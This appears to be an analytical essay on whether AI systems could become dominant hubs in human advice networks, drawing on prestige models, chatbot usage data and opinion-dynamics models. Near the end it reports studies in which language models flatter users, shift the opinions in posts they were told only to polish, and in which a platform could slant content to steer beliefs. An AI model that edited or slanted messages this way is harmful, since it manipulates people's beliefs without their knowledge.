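People usually defer to a prestigious person in front of others, who then do the same. In the endorsement model, everyone sees everyone's score. Others usually can't see when someone consults an AI, and many people deliberately hide it.

People have some reason to hide their use of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In those experiments, people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some trust, even when others already suspected it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that people would accept a loss themselves to punish someone for using a language model, and that they punished heavier use more. People who reported only a little use received harsher punishment than people whose light use others could observe.

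Most of the 19 computing students studied in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. One switched tabs when the professor was near. Some were open about it with close friends or with people who already used AI openly. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers have a particular reason to hide their AI use, because they depend on public reviews from clients who may think less of AI-assisted work.

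The endorsement model gives a rough idea of how much concealment would slow an AI's rise. With deference at half its critical value, a newcomer had to be about 1.5 times as attractive as an equally endorsed rival to take over. If people can see only a quarter of consultations of the newcomer but every consultation of its rivals, it has to be about 5.9 times as attractive as they are, four times the earlier requirement in the same large-group version of the model. In general, the required advantage is inversely proportional to the visible fraction. An AI could still spread because individuals find it useful, but it would get much less help from people seeing others consult it.

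The penalty may not last. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) tested code reviewers in a setting where AI use was routine and found no sign of the penalty that Gai and colleagues had reported in an earlier experiment. In that earlier experiment, reviewers who had adopted AI themselves also showed practically no bias against it, but they made up only 41% of the reviewers. Reviewers in the newer study were still biased by the seniority of the code's author, so human prestige continued to affect their judgment.

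If the penalty shrinks as more people use AI, openness could increase suddenly, because each person who admits to using it makes it easier for the next. Visible use would then attract more users, as the prestige models describe. Social pressure can also start to favour AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", but a lecturer kept quiet about a failed AI experiment because colleagues were so enthusiastic. Hiding failures like this makes an AI's reputation better than it deserves.

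Concealing an AI's role can also make people believe its answers more firmly. Suppose Heather and Garth each ask an AI whether a supplier is reliable, and each gives Fernando the answer as their own opinion. Fernando thinks two colleagues have reached the same conclusion independently, so he may believe it more firmly than if he had asked the AI himself. He also can't discount the answer for coming from an AI, because he doesn't know that it did. So the social penalty makes it easier for an AI to become the centre of a network without people noticing, even though it makes it harder for the AI to be acknowledged as the centre.

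| Assumption in the prestige models | How an AI differs | Effect on dominance |
|---|---|---|
| The leader draws interest to itself | It mostly draws interest to the subjects it talks about | Less likely through self-promotion, though an AI may decide who and what else gets attention |
| A hub learns news from those who consult it | It passes little from one user to another, and training takes months | Less likely for private and local news, with little change for published information |
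| The leader gives everyone the same message | It flatters each user, but its answers resemble those of other AI systems | More likely, especially for AI systems taken together and on subjects that users know little about |
| Influence doesn't depend on being right | Its record matters when users get prompt feedback | More likely for an AI that is usually right, with little protection where nobody can check |
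| Others can see who defers to the leader | People often consult it privately and may pay a social penalty for admitting it | Less likely for now as an acknowledged centre, but more likely as a hidden influence on belief |

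## Where the choice of whom to consult differs when AI is an option

The prophet's rise depends on both its power to impress and the rules for making and losing contacts. The simulated agents gradually reach the prophet through others they already know, they drop an old link for each new one, and no other agent has the same power. Conditions are different for people who start consulting an AI, and the differences affect both how likely an AI is to dominate and what kind of network would result.

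### No queue for advice

A popular person has little time for each follower, which naturally limits prestige, but this limit doesn't apply to the prophet or an AI. In Rosvall and Sneppen's model, an agent with 50 links talks 50 times as often as an agent with one, which fits an AI better than it fits a human leader.

*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which summarizes data from the app-analysis company Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026 and that each user spends about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT. That comes to roughly 3.6 billion hours a month, or the working time of more than 20 million full-time advisers.

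When people consult an AI, only their own time is still scarce. An AI can therefore be connected to everyone and still get very little of anyone's attention. Suppose 100 people each take the same share of their questions to one AI and divide the rest evenly among the other 99 people. The effective number of sources for the whole group is then as follows.

| Share of questions that go to the AI | Effective number of sources |
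|---|---|
| 10% | 55 |
| 30% | 11 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 70% | 2 |

The effective number falls to 2, as it did around the prophet with P = 10, only when the AI gets about 70% of everyone's questions. If we counted only its users, the AI would look completely dominant in all four cases, because it has 100 links in every row.

### A star without middle layers

Agents can link only to a friend's friend, so an agent four steps from the prophet needs three moves to link to it directly. With 100 agents and 150 links, each agent makes about one and a half moves in the time it takes to replace every link once. Reaching the prophet therefore takes about as long as replacing every link twice, even if every move brings the agent closer.

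At any moment, many agents are partway up the hierarchy, linked to someone closer to the prophet. Agents further down link to these intermediaries, which probably creates the hierarchy's middle layers.

A new user can consult an AI directly, without an introduction, so the network becomes a star, with everyone linked to the centre. A star is a perfect hierarchy by the measure of Mones and colleagues, and a shallow one by Czégel and Palla's. In a network with go-betweens, they can notice a mistake before they pass it on, or add mistakes of their own, whereas an AI's answer reaches each user directly. A star is also easier to leave, since a user who stops consulting the AI doesn't lose touch with anyone else.

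A diagram of such a star can be misleading, though, because the AI gives everyone its own answers but usually keeps its users' conversations separate. Suppose all ten people in Krackhardt's network start consulting the same AI and keep their old links. In the diagram, the AI is now on the only shortest route between 12 of the 45 pairs, including Andre and Jane, who used to be four steps apart. But if the AI keeps their conversations separate, Jane's news doesn't reach Andre through it, and Heather still controls what passes between Ike or Jane and the other seven.

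### AI on the links between people

An AI inside an email program can shape what people learn from each other without anyone consulting it. Suppose Ike writes to Heather, and her email program shows her an AI summary of his message. If all ten people read one another's messages this way, the AI is on all 18 links and so on every route between every pair, but it would not appear in a diagram of who asks whom for advice.

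Search works in much the same way when an AI summarizes the web pages it has found. The user is trying to get information from the people who wrote those pages, and the AI is an intermediary.

This position gives an AI much more control over routes than the centre of a star network does, and users don't have to trust the AI or even choose it. How much it could change a group's beliefs depends on what it does to the messages, which can be studied with models of AI-edited communication.

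The usual figures on AI use mostly miss this kind of influence. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of web-traffic estimates, gives Microsoft's Copilot 0.7% of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites. It adds that most use of Copilot happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software, where the estimates don't count it.

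### Changing sources between questions

Rosvall and Sneppen made contacts in their model change much more slowly than conversations. They explain that otherwise anybody could get reliable information from anybody, and the structure of the network would hardly matter.

Someone who uses AI can ask one system about a contract and another about a recipe a minute later, and she doesn't need to know anything about the network to find either. In principle, an AI could therefore win or lose a central position within days, and the persistence that Kawakatsu and colleagues found in their endorsement model would be much weaker.

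Most people seem to stay with one system. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 regularly used only one, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Apptopia, which analyses app use, counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month. Looser definitions give higher figures for using more than one. The investment firm a16z reports that about 20% of people who use ChatGPT's website in a given week also use Gemini, Google's chatbot, that week.

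PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* claims that people switch between assistants according to the task, but its figures don't really support this. For shopping, 60% use ChatGPT and 57% use Gemini. For entertainment and hobbies, 65% use ChatGPT and 59% use Gemini. If people were choosing a different assistant for each task, the gap between the two should change by much more than three points.

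How quickly people could change sources is a poor guide to how often they do. Out of habit, people change their links to AI systems more slowly than they could, which makes those links somewhat more like the links in the model.

### Defaults, bundles and prices

People pick a prestigious person to learn from, but an AI may come with their phone or their employer's software. Huang attributes Gemini's growth in Europe, the US, Japan and South Korea partly to its inclusion in Android, Google's phone system, and in other Google services. TechRadar also links Gemini's growth to Android, as well as to Chrome and Google's search engine and office software.

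The timing of Gemini's growth is only weak evidence that Google's distribution caused it, because Google was also improving the product. Gemini's share of web visits also fell from 28.6% in June 2026 to 24.7% in October, although Google's distribution probably hadn't worsened.

Traffic to Microsoft's Copilot website suggests that a default brings people to an AI more easily than it keeps them there. Monthly US visits rose from 21.5 million in February 2026 to between 40 and 48 million from March to June. About two-thirds of these visits ended after a single page, and Momentic thinks that another Microsoft product was probably sending people there. By October, monthly visits had fallen to 21.9 million.

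Price seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for individuals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charges software developers about a third as much for its leading model's output as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its chatbot gets 32.1% of visits in Russia but only 1.0% in the US. Momentic notes that the low price coincides with DeepSeek's strength in Russia and China. But the price is the same in the US, so language, politics or the availability of rivals probably explains more of the difference than price does. People who use a chatbot's website also don't normally pay the price charged to developers.

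In the endorsement model, making an AI the default has the same effect as making it more attractive. If a place on the home screen made people twice as likely to ask a particular AI, that would exceed the factor of 1.5 that a newcomer needs when deference is at half its critical value, even if the AI's answers were no better.

Being the default can also make a system look prestigious. When people hear that hundreds of millions of others use a system, they may take this as a sign of quality, even if many of those users never chose it. Brand and colleagues could not rule out from their quiz that people follow such a count even when it reflects random choices.

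Companies can also move many users at once, whereas agents in the prophet model change contacts one at a time. Microsoft began redirecting Copilot's website to a new address in September 2026, and by October the new address had 49.1 million of its 80.1 million visits worldwide. This change was harmless because the assistant stayed the same. But a company can just as easily replace the model behind a familiar name, and millions of people would then have a new source without choosing it, many of them without knowing.

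### Several candidates for the centre

Several companies compete to provide the AI that people consult, whereas the prophet has no rival. The table shows shares of worldwide visits to the seven chatbot websites that Momentic covers. The last column is calculated from the separate shares of all seven.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Other four | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
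| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 16.6% | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 9.7% | 2.6 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 6.9% | 2.5 |

Other measures also put ChatGPT's share at about half. PYMNTS cites Sensor Tower figures that give ChatGPT 46.4% of users at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Fortune (2026) reports Apptopia's figures for apps, in which ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. The press sometimes gives much higher figures, such as TechRadar's 76.85% for April 2026. These come from the analytics company Statcounter and measure visits that chatbots send to other websites, not how much people use the chatbots.

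The most visited AI assistant also differs between countries. ChatGPT has 68.2% of visits in the United Kingdom, but Gemini is slightly ahead of it in Italy. In China, DeepSeek has 73.2% of visits to these seven assistants, and some Chinese assistants outside the seven are even larger. If AI systems come to dominate, different ones may do so in different countries.

ChatGPT started with three-quarters of the attention and lost more than 20 percentage points in about 15 months, so popularity alone doesn't seem to decide which system wins. If people deferred strongly enough to the most popular system, it should have kept its share or gained more. Either people don't care much which system is the most popular, or ChatGPT's rivals had advantages that outweighed its popularity, possibly including Google's distribution.

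ChatGPT mostly kept its users, however. Its share fell because visits to Gemini and Claude grew while visits to its own website stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026.

Apptopia found a similar pattern among individuals. It measured how long people spent in their usual chatbot app on days they used it, and compared the 30 days before they downloaded a rival with the 30 days after. In three of the four combinations it examined, people kept using the new app but also spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude. Their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. People who download a second chatbot may be getting more interested in AI generally, which would raise their use of both.

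A dispute in March 2026 gave people a strong reason to leave ChatGPT. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans removed the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate in the worst week. Huang reports that many of them seemed to switch to Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had turned down a partnership with the Pentagon. Visits to Claude's website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March. But ChatGPT soon led in daily downloads again and had 62.9% of US visits in October, so its reputation affected which AI some people used, but not enough to remove it from first place.

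Competition also protects a population more than it protects any one person in it. Web visits worldwide are spread over an effective number of 2.5 chatbots, but for someone who uses only one, the effective number of chatbots is 1, however many others exist. There can also be fewer separate sources than brands. Copilot uses models from OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own, and Perplexity sends questions to other companies' models. Even models from different companies tend to give similar answers, so competing systems may still influence beliefs in much the same direction.

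### Whether an AI replaces a colleague

In the simulated network, every new link replaces an old one, but a person can start consulting an AI without dropping anyone. Someone who has 20 conversations a week with colleagues and adds ten with an AI then has a third of her conversations with the AI. She may still drop some colleagues, either because she has less time or because she no longer needs them.

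Two studies reached opposite results on whether using AI leads people to consult their colleagues more or less. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in a European technology services firm. Employees with an AI assistant became significantly more central among their colleagues than those without one, with more connections and more frequent exchanges of knowledge. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which workers read short descriptions of situations at work. They were less inclined to ask a colleague for help when they imagined having used AI for the task.

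| | Field experiment | Vignette study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 employees in 42 teams | 248 US office workers who used AI at least a few times a week |
| Comparison | Random assignment to an assistant or to work as usual | Each person rated about eight situations with AI and two without |
| Period | Three months | A single imagined task with a deadline the same day |
| Tool | An assistant customised with the firm's knowledge | A general or company-specific assistant, used privately or where colleagues could see |
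| Outcome | Position in networks of collaboration and knowledge sharing | Intention to value, seek and use a colleague's feedback |

In the vignette study, AI lowered the intention to seek help by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about a third of a standard deviation based on the variation in Chow and colleagues' pilot data. People's comfort with involving the colleague, which was scored separately, fell by about the same amount.

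When AI was an option, people were less willing to consult a colleague, but the size of the drop depended on the task. It was 0.41 points for brainstorming and 0.26 for getting feedback on a piece of work. The drops for seeking reassurance (0.17) and looking up information (0.12) were too small to distinguish from zero. People were already least likely to involve a colleague when looking things up, so AI had less to replace. Without AI, they were nearly as willing to ask a colleague for ideas as for reassurance, but with AI they were almost as reluctant to ask for ideas as for information. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from coworkers.

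These results can be compatible with the field experiment, because someone who asks for less help may also be asked for help more often. Suppose Garth gets an assistant that can search the firm's past projects. He asks Diane two fewer questions a week, but three other colleagues start coming to him because he can now answer their questions, which makes him more central in the network. Chow and colleagues' study would detect only the drop in his own questions, while the field experiment could detect both changes.

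Similarly, one explanation that Büchsenschuss and colleagues propose is that AI makes employees more valuable as sources of knowledge. Knowledge-sharing centrality rose more for technical support staff than for sales staff, as expected if colleagues were going to people who already had expertise. If so, AI can rebuild a middle layer in the star, because some people consult a colleague who consults the AI.

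They also suggest that the assistant frees up time to work with others. Another version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, proposes instead that the assistant makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the network changed than it does for any explanation of the change.

The benefit might also shrink if everybody had the assistant. In the experiment, employees who had it could have attracted questions that would otherwise have gone to those without it. This would make the first group more central and the second less so, widening the difference between them even if the total number of exchanges stayed the same. Büchsenschuss and colleagues report that users had more connections, but giving the assistant to the whole firm would remove the advantage of being one of the few who have it.

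The type of tool does not seem to explain the disagreement. A company-specific assistant may give people more to discuss with colleagues than a general chatbot does, but when Chow and colleagues compared the two, the intention to seek help differed by only 0.03 points. Their participants had only read about the assistants, so months of using one might have a different effect.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* describes a six-month trial of Microsoft's office assistant at 66 large firms. The comparison group matters here too, because workers without the assistant could still use tools such as ChatGPT.

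If the same was true in the field experiment, it measured the effect of adding a customised assistant to ordinary AI use, and the effect of AI itself could be different.

 

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) says that an assistant inside office software could make AI easier to use even for people who already have access to a chatbot.

Whether colleagues could see the AI being used made a much bigger difference in the vignettes. People were 0.31 points less inclined to seek help after using AI privately than after using it in a workspace shared with colleagues. Since the average fall was 0.24 points, this suggests a fall of about 0.4 points for private use and 0.1 for shared use. Participants explained that a colleague in a shared workspace would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves.

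Office workers who hide their AI use probably learn less from one another. Xia, Constantinides and Sarkar (2026) interviewed 19 office workers for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*. The workers saw the ability to remove signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise, which left them with fewer opportunities to learn from colleagues.

On some tasks, an AI can make a colleague unnecessary. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. But people may still want to work together, and a team with AI may have advantages over an individual with AI.

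Little evidence supports the model's rule that people lose an old link whenever they add a new one. The field experiment is stronger evidence of what happens to working relationships, because it measured real networks over several months. The vignette study is better evidence that AI can replace particular requests for help, especially requests for ideas. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens when a whole generation of employees starts work with AI available.

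New employees may be the most affected, since they have few contacts. Zhao, in *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, describes a survey of more than 400 people in their first six months on the job. Those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to ask AI, while those who wanted to show their ability tended to ask colleagues. Help from AI was associated with getting work done faster, and help from colleagues with a stronger sense of belonging. Because people chose whom to ask, existing differences between them may explain part of these associations.

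Relying on AI can also become a habit. Chow and colleagues cite research by Zhai and Qu in which workers who got help from AI felt less indebted than those who asked a colleague, and went on to ask AI more often. A newcomer who starts this way may never make contacts or find out which colleagues know what, and would then have nobody else to ask if the AI's answers got worse.

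## Models of belief that include an AI source

Models of opinion dynamics describe what people believe, not how often they consult a source. They take as given how much weight each person puts on each source and calculate where everyone's opinions end up. In the models that include an AI, the AI's own answer may end up with all of the influence or none, depending mainly on whether people hold on to their first opinions and whether the AI learns from its users.

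### Averaging other people's opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest rule in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, which may include their own. Suppose Ike gives equal weight to Heather's and Jane's opinions and none to his own. If they think a used van is worth $9,000 and $11,000, his next estimate is $10,000. The group eventually agrees if everyone can influence everyone else through some chain of listeners and opinions don't keep swinging back and forth.

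The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weight on each person's opinion is their influence weight. When links are mutual and people listen equally to all their contacts, a person's influence weight is their number of links divided by the total for everyone. That total is 36 in Krackhardt's network, because each of the 18 links counts for two people. Diane, with six links, has a weight of 17%, and Jane, with one, has 3%. The rewiring that linked Diane to all the others would raise her weight to 25%.

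Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when such a group finds the truth. Everyone in their model starts with an estimate equal to the true value plus an independent random error, so a large group has enough information to get very close. They proved that the group's beliefs converge to the true value as it grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero.

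A star network fails this test. Suppose one central person gives equal weight to every member's opinion, including her own, while everyone else gives half their weight to their own opinion and half to hers. Her weight in the group's final opinion is 36% in a group of ten and still 33% in a group of 1,000. The larger group's final opinion has a typical error about a third as large as one person's, whereas weighting everyone equally would reduce it to about a thirtieth.

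Golub and Jackson show that a small group prevents learning if it keeps a lasting share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. The group can do this without being anyone's main source. They also show that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right.

Under DeGroot's rule, people don't notice when the same information reaches them twice by different routes, and they never change how much they trust anyone.

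### An AI that never changes its answer

Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.05 to an AI and 0.95 to other people. They all think a van is worth $10,000, and the AI always answers $8,000. The gap between their estimate and the AI's shrinks by 5% each round, so it halves in about 14 rounds and falls to a tenth in about 45. In the long run the gap approaches zero, so the AI has an influence weight of 1 and people's starting opinions have no effect on the final estimate.

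If a source's view never changes, everyone who keeps averaging will eventually converge on it, however few of them listen to the source directly. Using the AI less only delays this. The gap would take roughly 80 rounds to halve if Diane were the only one of the ten to listen to the AI, still at a weight of 0.05, and roughly 500 if Jane were the only one.

The result is so extreme because nobody remembers why they thought the van was worth $10,000. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule in which people always keep some weight on their first opinion. Suppose that weight is 0.4, with 0.5 on peers and 0.1 on the AI. If attention among peers is evenly spread, the group's average stops changing when

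average = 0.4 × first opinions + 0.5 × average + 0.1 × AI

which gives 80% first opinions and 20% AI. The group settles at $9,600 instead of $8,000.

| Weight on first opinion | Weight on peers | Weight on AI | AI's share of the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |

The AI's share of influence is the weight people give it divided by the combined weight they give it and their own first opinions. Only the weight on first opinions limits the AI's influence. Listening to peers doesn't dilute it, because the peers have been listening to the AI too.

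If everyone stops using the AI after 14 rounds, the group will keep valuing the van at about $9,000 under DeGroot's rule, but its average estimate will return to $10,000 under Friedkin and Johnsen's. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule better fits the persuasion experiments, in which most of the AI's effect had faded months later. But those experiments were about policies on which people already had opinions. Someone who has never thought about the price of vans has little prior opinion to return to, so DeGroot's rule may be more accurate on unfamiliar subjects.

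### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Real AI systems don't keep the same answer for ever. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added an AI to DeGroot's model that repeatedly retrains on what people believe. It starts with no information of its own. Its first answer is an average of people's starting opinions, weighted by how much each person contributes to the training data. After that, two rules apply in every round:

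new AI answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × current average of the training data

new opinion = (1 − β) × average of contacts + β × AI answer

So β is how much people rely on the AI, and ρ (rho) is how slowly it updates. When everyone relies on it equally, their general formula gives its first answer a long-run weight of

β / (1 − ρ + β)

At β = 0.3, the AI's influence is 25% if it is fast (ρ = 0.1) and 75% if it is slow (ρ = 0.9). The slow AI has more influence because it stays near its first answer while people move towards that answer.

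This influence belongs to whoever supplied the training data. Suppose ten people listen equally to one another, so that each has a weight of 10% without the AI. If Jane writes everything the AI trains on, her weight rises to 32.5% with the fast AI and 77.5% with the slow one. If all ten contribute equally, each still has 10%, so the slow AI can have 75% of the weight in the network without changing whose opinions prevail.

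#### Why fast updating is risky

Acemoglu and colleagues then divided people into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. For example, suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to have a link within their own group as across groups. Everyone's information is equally good, so the majority should have two-thirds of the influence. Without an AI it has 78%, because its members hear one another's opinions so often.

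The table applies their formula to an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. It shows the majority's share of influence, which would ideally be 67%.

| Reliance on the AI | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in both groups | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 85% | 76% | 68% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it helps at any of these speeds. But when the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly at all, the fast AI is worse than no AI. The minority mostly repeats the AI, which mostly repeats the majority, while the majority behaves much as it would without the AI. The slow AI avoids this because it preserves the mixture of opinions from before people influenced one another.

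The main theorem generalises this result. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve learning at every level of segregation in a given range and for every pattern of reliance. They proved that a range of training weights does this when ρ is above a threshold, but practically none do when it is below. The developers of a fast AI therefore can't choose safe training weights without knowing how people are connected and who relies on the AI, though the theorem doesn't show that a fast AI always does harm.

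Updating the AI slowly does not correct for skewed training data. If 90% of the training weight in the example goes to the majority and both groups have a reliance of 0.3, the majority's influence is 86% with the fast AI and 89% with the slow one. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving it more than 80% of the training weight always makes learning worse than without the AI, and that greater segregation increases the harm.

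Favouring the minority is not a reliable correction either. When people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority more than half the training weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation but overcorrects in a well-mixed population. It also doesn't help in a very divided population, because the groups talk too little for the majority's information to balance the AI.

The model also makes slow updating look better than it would be in practice. People in the model receive information only once, at the start, so an AI that stays close to its first answer misses nothing. On a question whose answer changes, such as the price of vans, that AI would be out of date, so the theorem is more relevant to questions whose answers are fairly stable.

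### One global AI or several local ones

To represent groups that know about one subject but not another, Acemoglu and colleagues gave each of their two groups direct information about a different topic. They then compared one global AI with two local aggregators, each trained only on the group that knows about its topic. A local aggregator could be a specialised AI, a local newspaper or a professional body. The group informed about a topic relies more on that topic's aggregator than the other group does.

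They proved that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic. The next table continues the example with ρ = 0.1 and shows the informed group's share of influence on the topic it knows about, which would ideally be 100%. Reliance on the global AI is 0.3, and reliance on each local aggregator is 0.3 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other.

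| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 78% | 22% |
| One global AI | 71% | 29% |
| Two local aggregators | 89% | 58% |

The second result follows from the first. With no aggregator, the two groups' shares add up to 100%. The total is still 100% with a global AI, because the AI gives each group the same weight on every topic, so any influence one group gains, the other loses. Local aggregators raise both shares, so the total exceeds 100%, and a global AI can't match them on both topics.

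But this argument assumes that the global AI uses the same training weights for every topic, which real models need not do. A general model can learn medicine mainly from medical texts and local history from local historians, and could then have much of the advantage that the theorem gives only to specialised systems. The argument also assumes that somebody already knows which group to train each local aggregator on. The field studies of prestige and skill suggest that identifying who is well informed is often the hardest part. The result is a good reason to weight sources by topic, but a weaker reason to prefer many small systems to one large one.

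### People who listen only to similar views

In DeGroot's model, people listen to their contacts no matter how much they disagree. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) simulates 500 people who ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Such people often end up in separate clusters of opinion. The simulation also includes an AI oracle that has no direct knowledge of the subject. In the basic version, it answers with the average opinion of the whole community.

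When everyone gave the oracle some weight, even as little as 0.01, all opinions converged. To see why, suppose there are two equal clusters at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people listen only to the oracle and to opinions within 0.08 of their own. The oracle answers 0.5, and both clusters move 1% of the remaining distance towards it each round. After about 200 rounds the clusters are within 0.08 of each other, and they merge.

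If people also ignored the oracle when its answer was too far from their own view, the clusters usually survived. So an AI that gives everyone the same answer may unite a divided population only if people listen to it when they disagree with it. A flattering AI that moves towards each user's view would keep its audience, but the oracle united people by giving them all the same answer.

Rodrigo also let people consult evidence about the true value. If everyone did, they all reached the truth, but the oracle could slow them down. For example, people who share a wrong opinion and give evidence a weight of 0.08 close 8% of the gap to the truth each round. If they then give 0.32 of their total weight to an oracle that repeats their opinion, they close only about 5%.

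When only some people had evidence, giving everyone access to the oracle could bring the whole community to the truth under certain conditions. The oracle passed on informed opinions to people who would otherwise have ignored them.

Training the oracle only on people with evidence made no marked difference to how close the community came to the truth. This seems to conflict with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that training weights matter a great deal. The results probably differ because informed people in Rodrigo's model consult their evidence in every round and keep correcting the average, whereas people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model get their information only once. Rodrigo ran each combination of settings only five times, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the exact figures.

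### AI that edits messages between people

An AI can also influence belief by changing what people say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. All the models shifted the opinions expressed, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

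A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of its edits to other people's messages, and on atheism its edits went against its stated opinion. Stated opinions are therefore a poor predictor of how a model will edit messages.

Tsirtsis and colleagues added such edits to Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. In the simplest version, the AI moves every message part of the way towards a neutral point of its own. They compare it to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, to whom everybody listens. If people keep a weight λ (lambda) on their first opinion and edits preserve a fraction m of each message's opinion, the shift in the group's average is

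(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the average change that one round of editing would make to people's first opinions. This applies when everyone is equally stubborn and attention is evenly spread.

Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 40 out of 100, the AI's neutral point is 60, and each edit moves a message a tenth of the way toward that point. One round of editing adds 2 points. If people keep a weight of 0.3 on their first opinions, the average eventually rises by 3.8 points. If that weight is only 0.1, it rises by 9.5. The network amplifies the bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, where λ is the weight on first opinions and m is the share of a message's original position that an edit preserves. This is likely when edits are light and people are fairly open to others.

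The arithmetic is the same as for an AI that people consult knowingly. With λ = 0.3, people in effect give a weight of 0.3 to their first opinion, 0.63 to their peers and 0.07 to the AI. The AI's share is therefore 0.07 / 0.37, or 19%. But because people here haven't decided to trust the AI, they can't respond by trusting it less.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users and editing patterns measured from one of the models. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The change in opinion can still be modest if the one-off bias is small.

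The neutral point can depend on a single instruction. On the social network X, the AI model Grok explains posts to readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from its published instructions and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. The explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

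### Predictions that pull opinion together

The AI in the next model has no opinion and adds no bias, but still reduces disagreement. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. People form a starting opinion partly from their own convictions and partly from this content, then talk to their contacts. The platform observes what they say afterwards and uses it as the next prediction.

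Suppose Ike's support for a proposed law is 20 out of 100 and Jane's is 80. Each gives half their weight to their own starting opinion and half to the other's current one. Without the platform, they settle at 40 and 60. The platform detects these opinions and shows Ike content for someone at 40, although his starting opinion was 20. Both therefore start the next conversation closer to each other.

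| Weight on the platform's content | Ike settles at | Jane settles at | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 44 | 56 | 12 points |
| 0.9 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 3 points |

The predictions are accurate and the average stays at 50, but each round the platform replaces part of people's original beliefs with the compromise they reached in the previous round. Wu and colleagues proved that disagreement keeps shrinking as people rely more on the platform, if everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally open to influence. As that reliance approaches 1, the group approaches consensus, even in less regular networks.

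Predictions can also carry influence between people who have no link. If the platform can't observe someone, it may predict that person's opinion from the average opinion of the people it can observe. A change in one observed person's convictions then affects the unobserved person, even if the unobserved person never listens to peers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) illustrates this with online shopping. Someone looks at five products and buys a laptop, and a stranger who looks at the same five the next day gets a recommendation for that laptop.

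This kind of platform controls routes between people without contributing an opinion of its own. Wu and colleagues show that it could also use those routes deliberately. If it ignores what one person says and always shows that person the same slanted content, it moves other people's opinions too. The effect is larger when those other people rely more on the platform, because its accurate predictions for them preserve and repeat the change.

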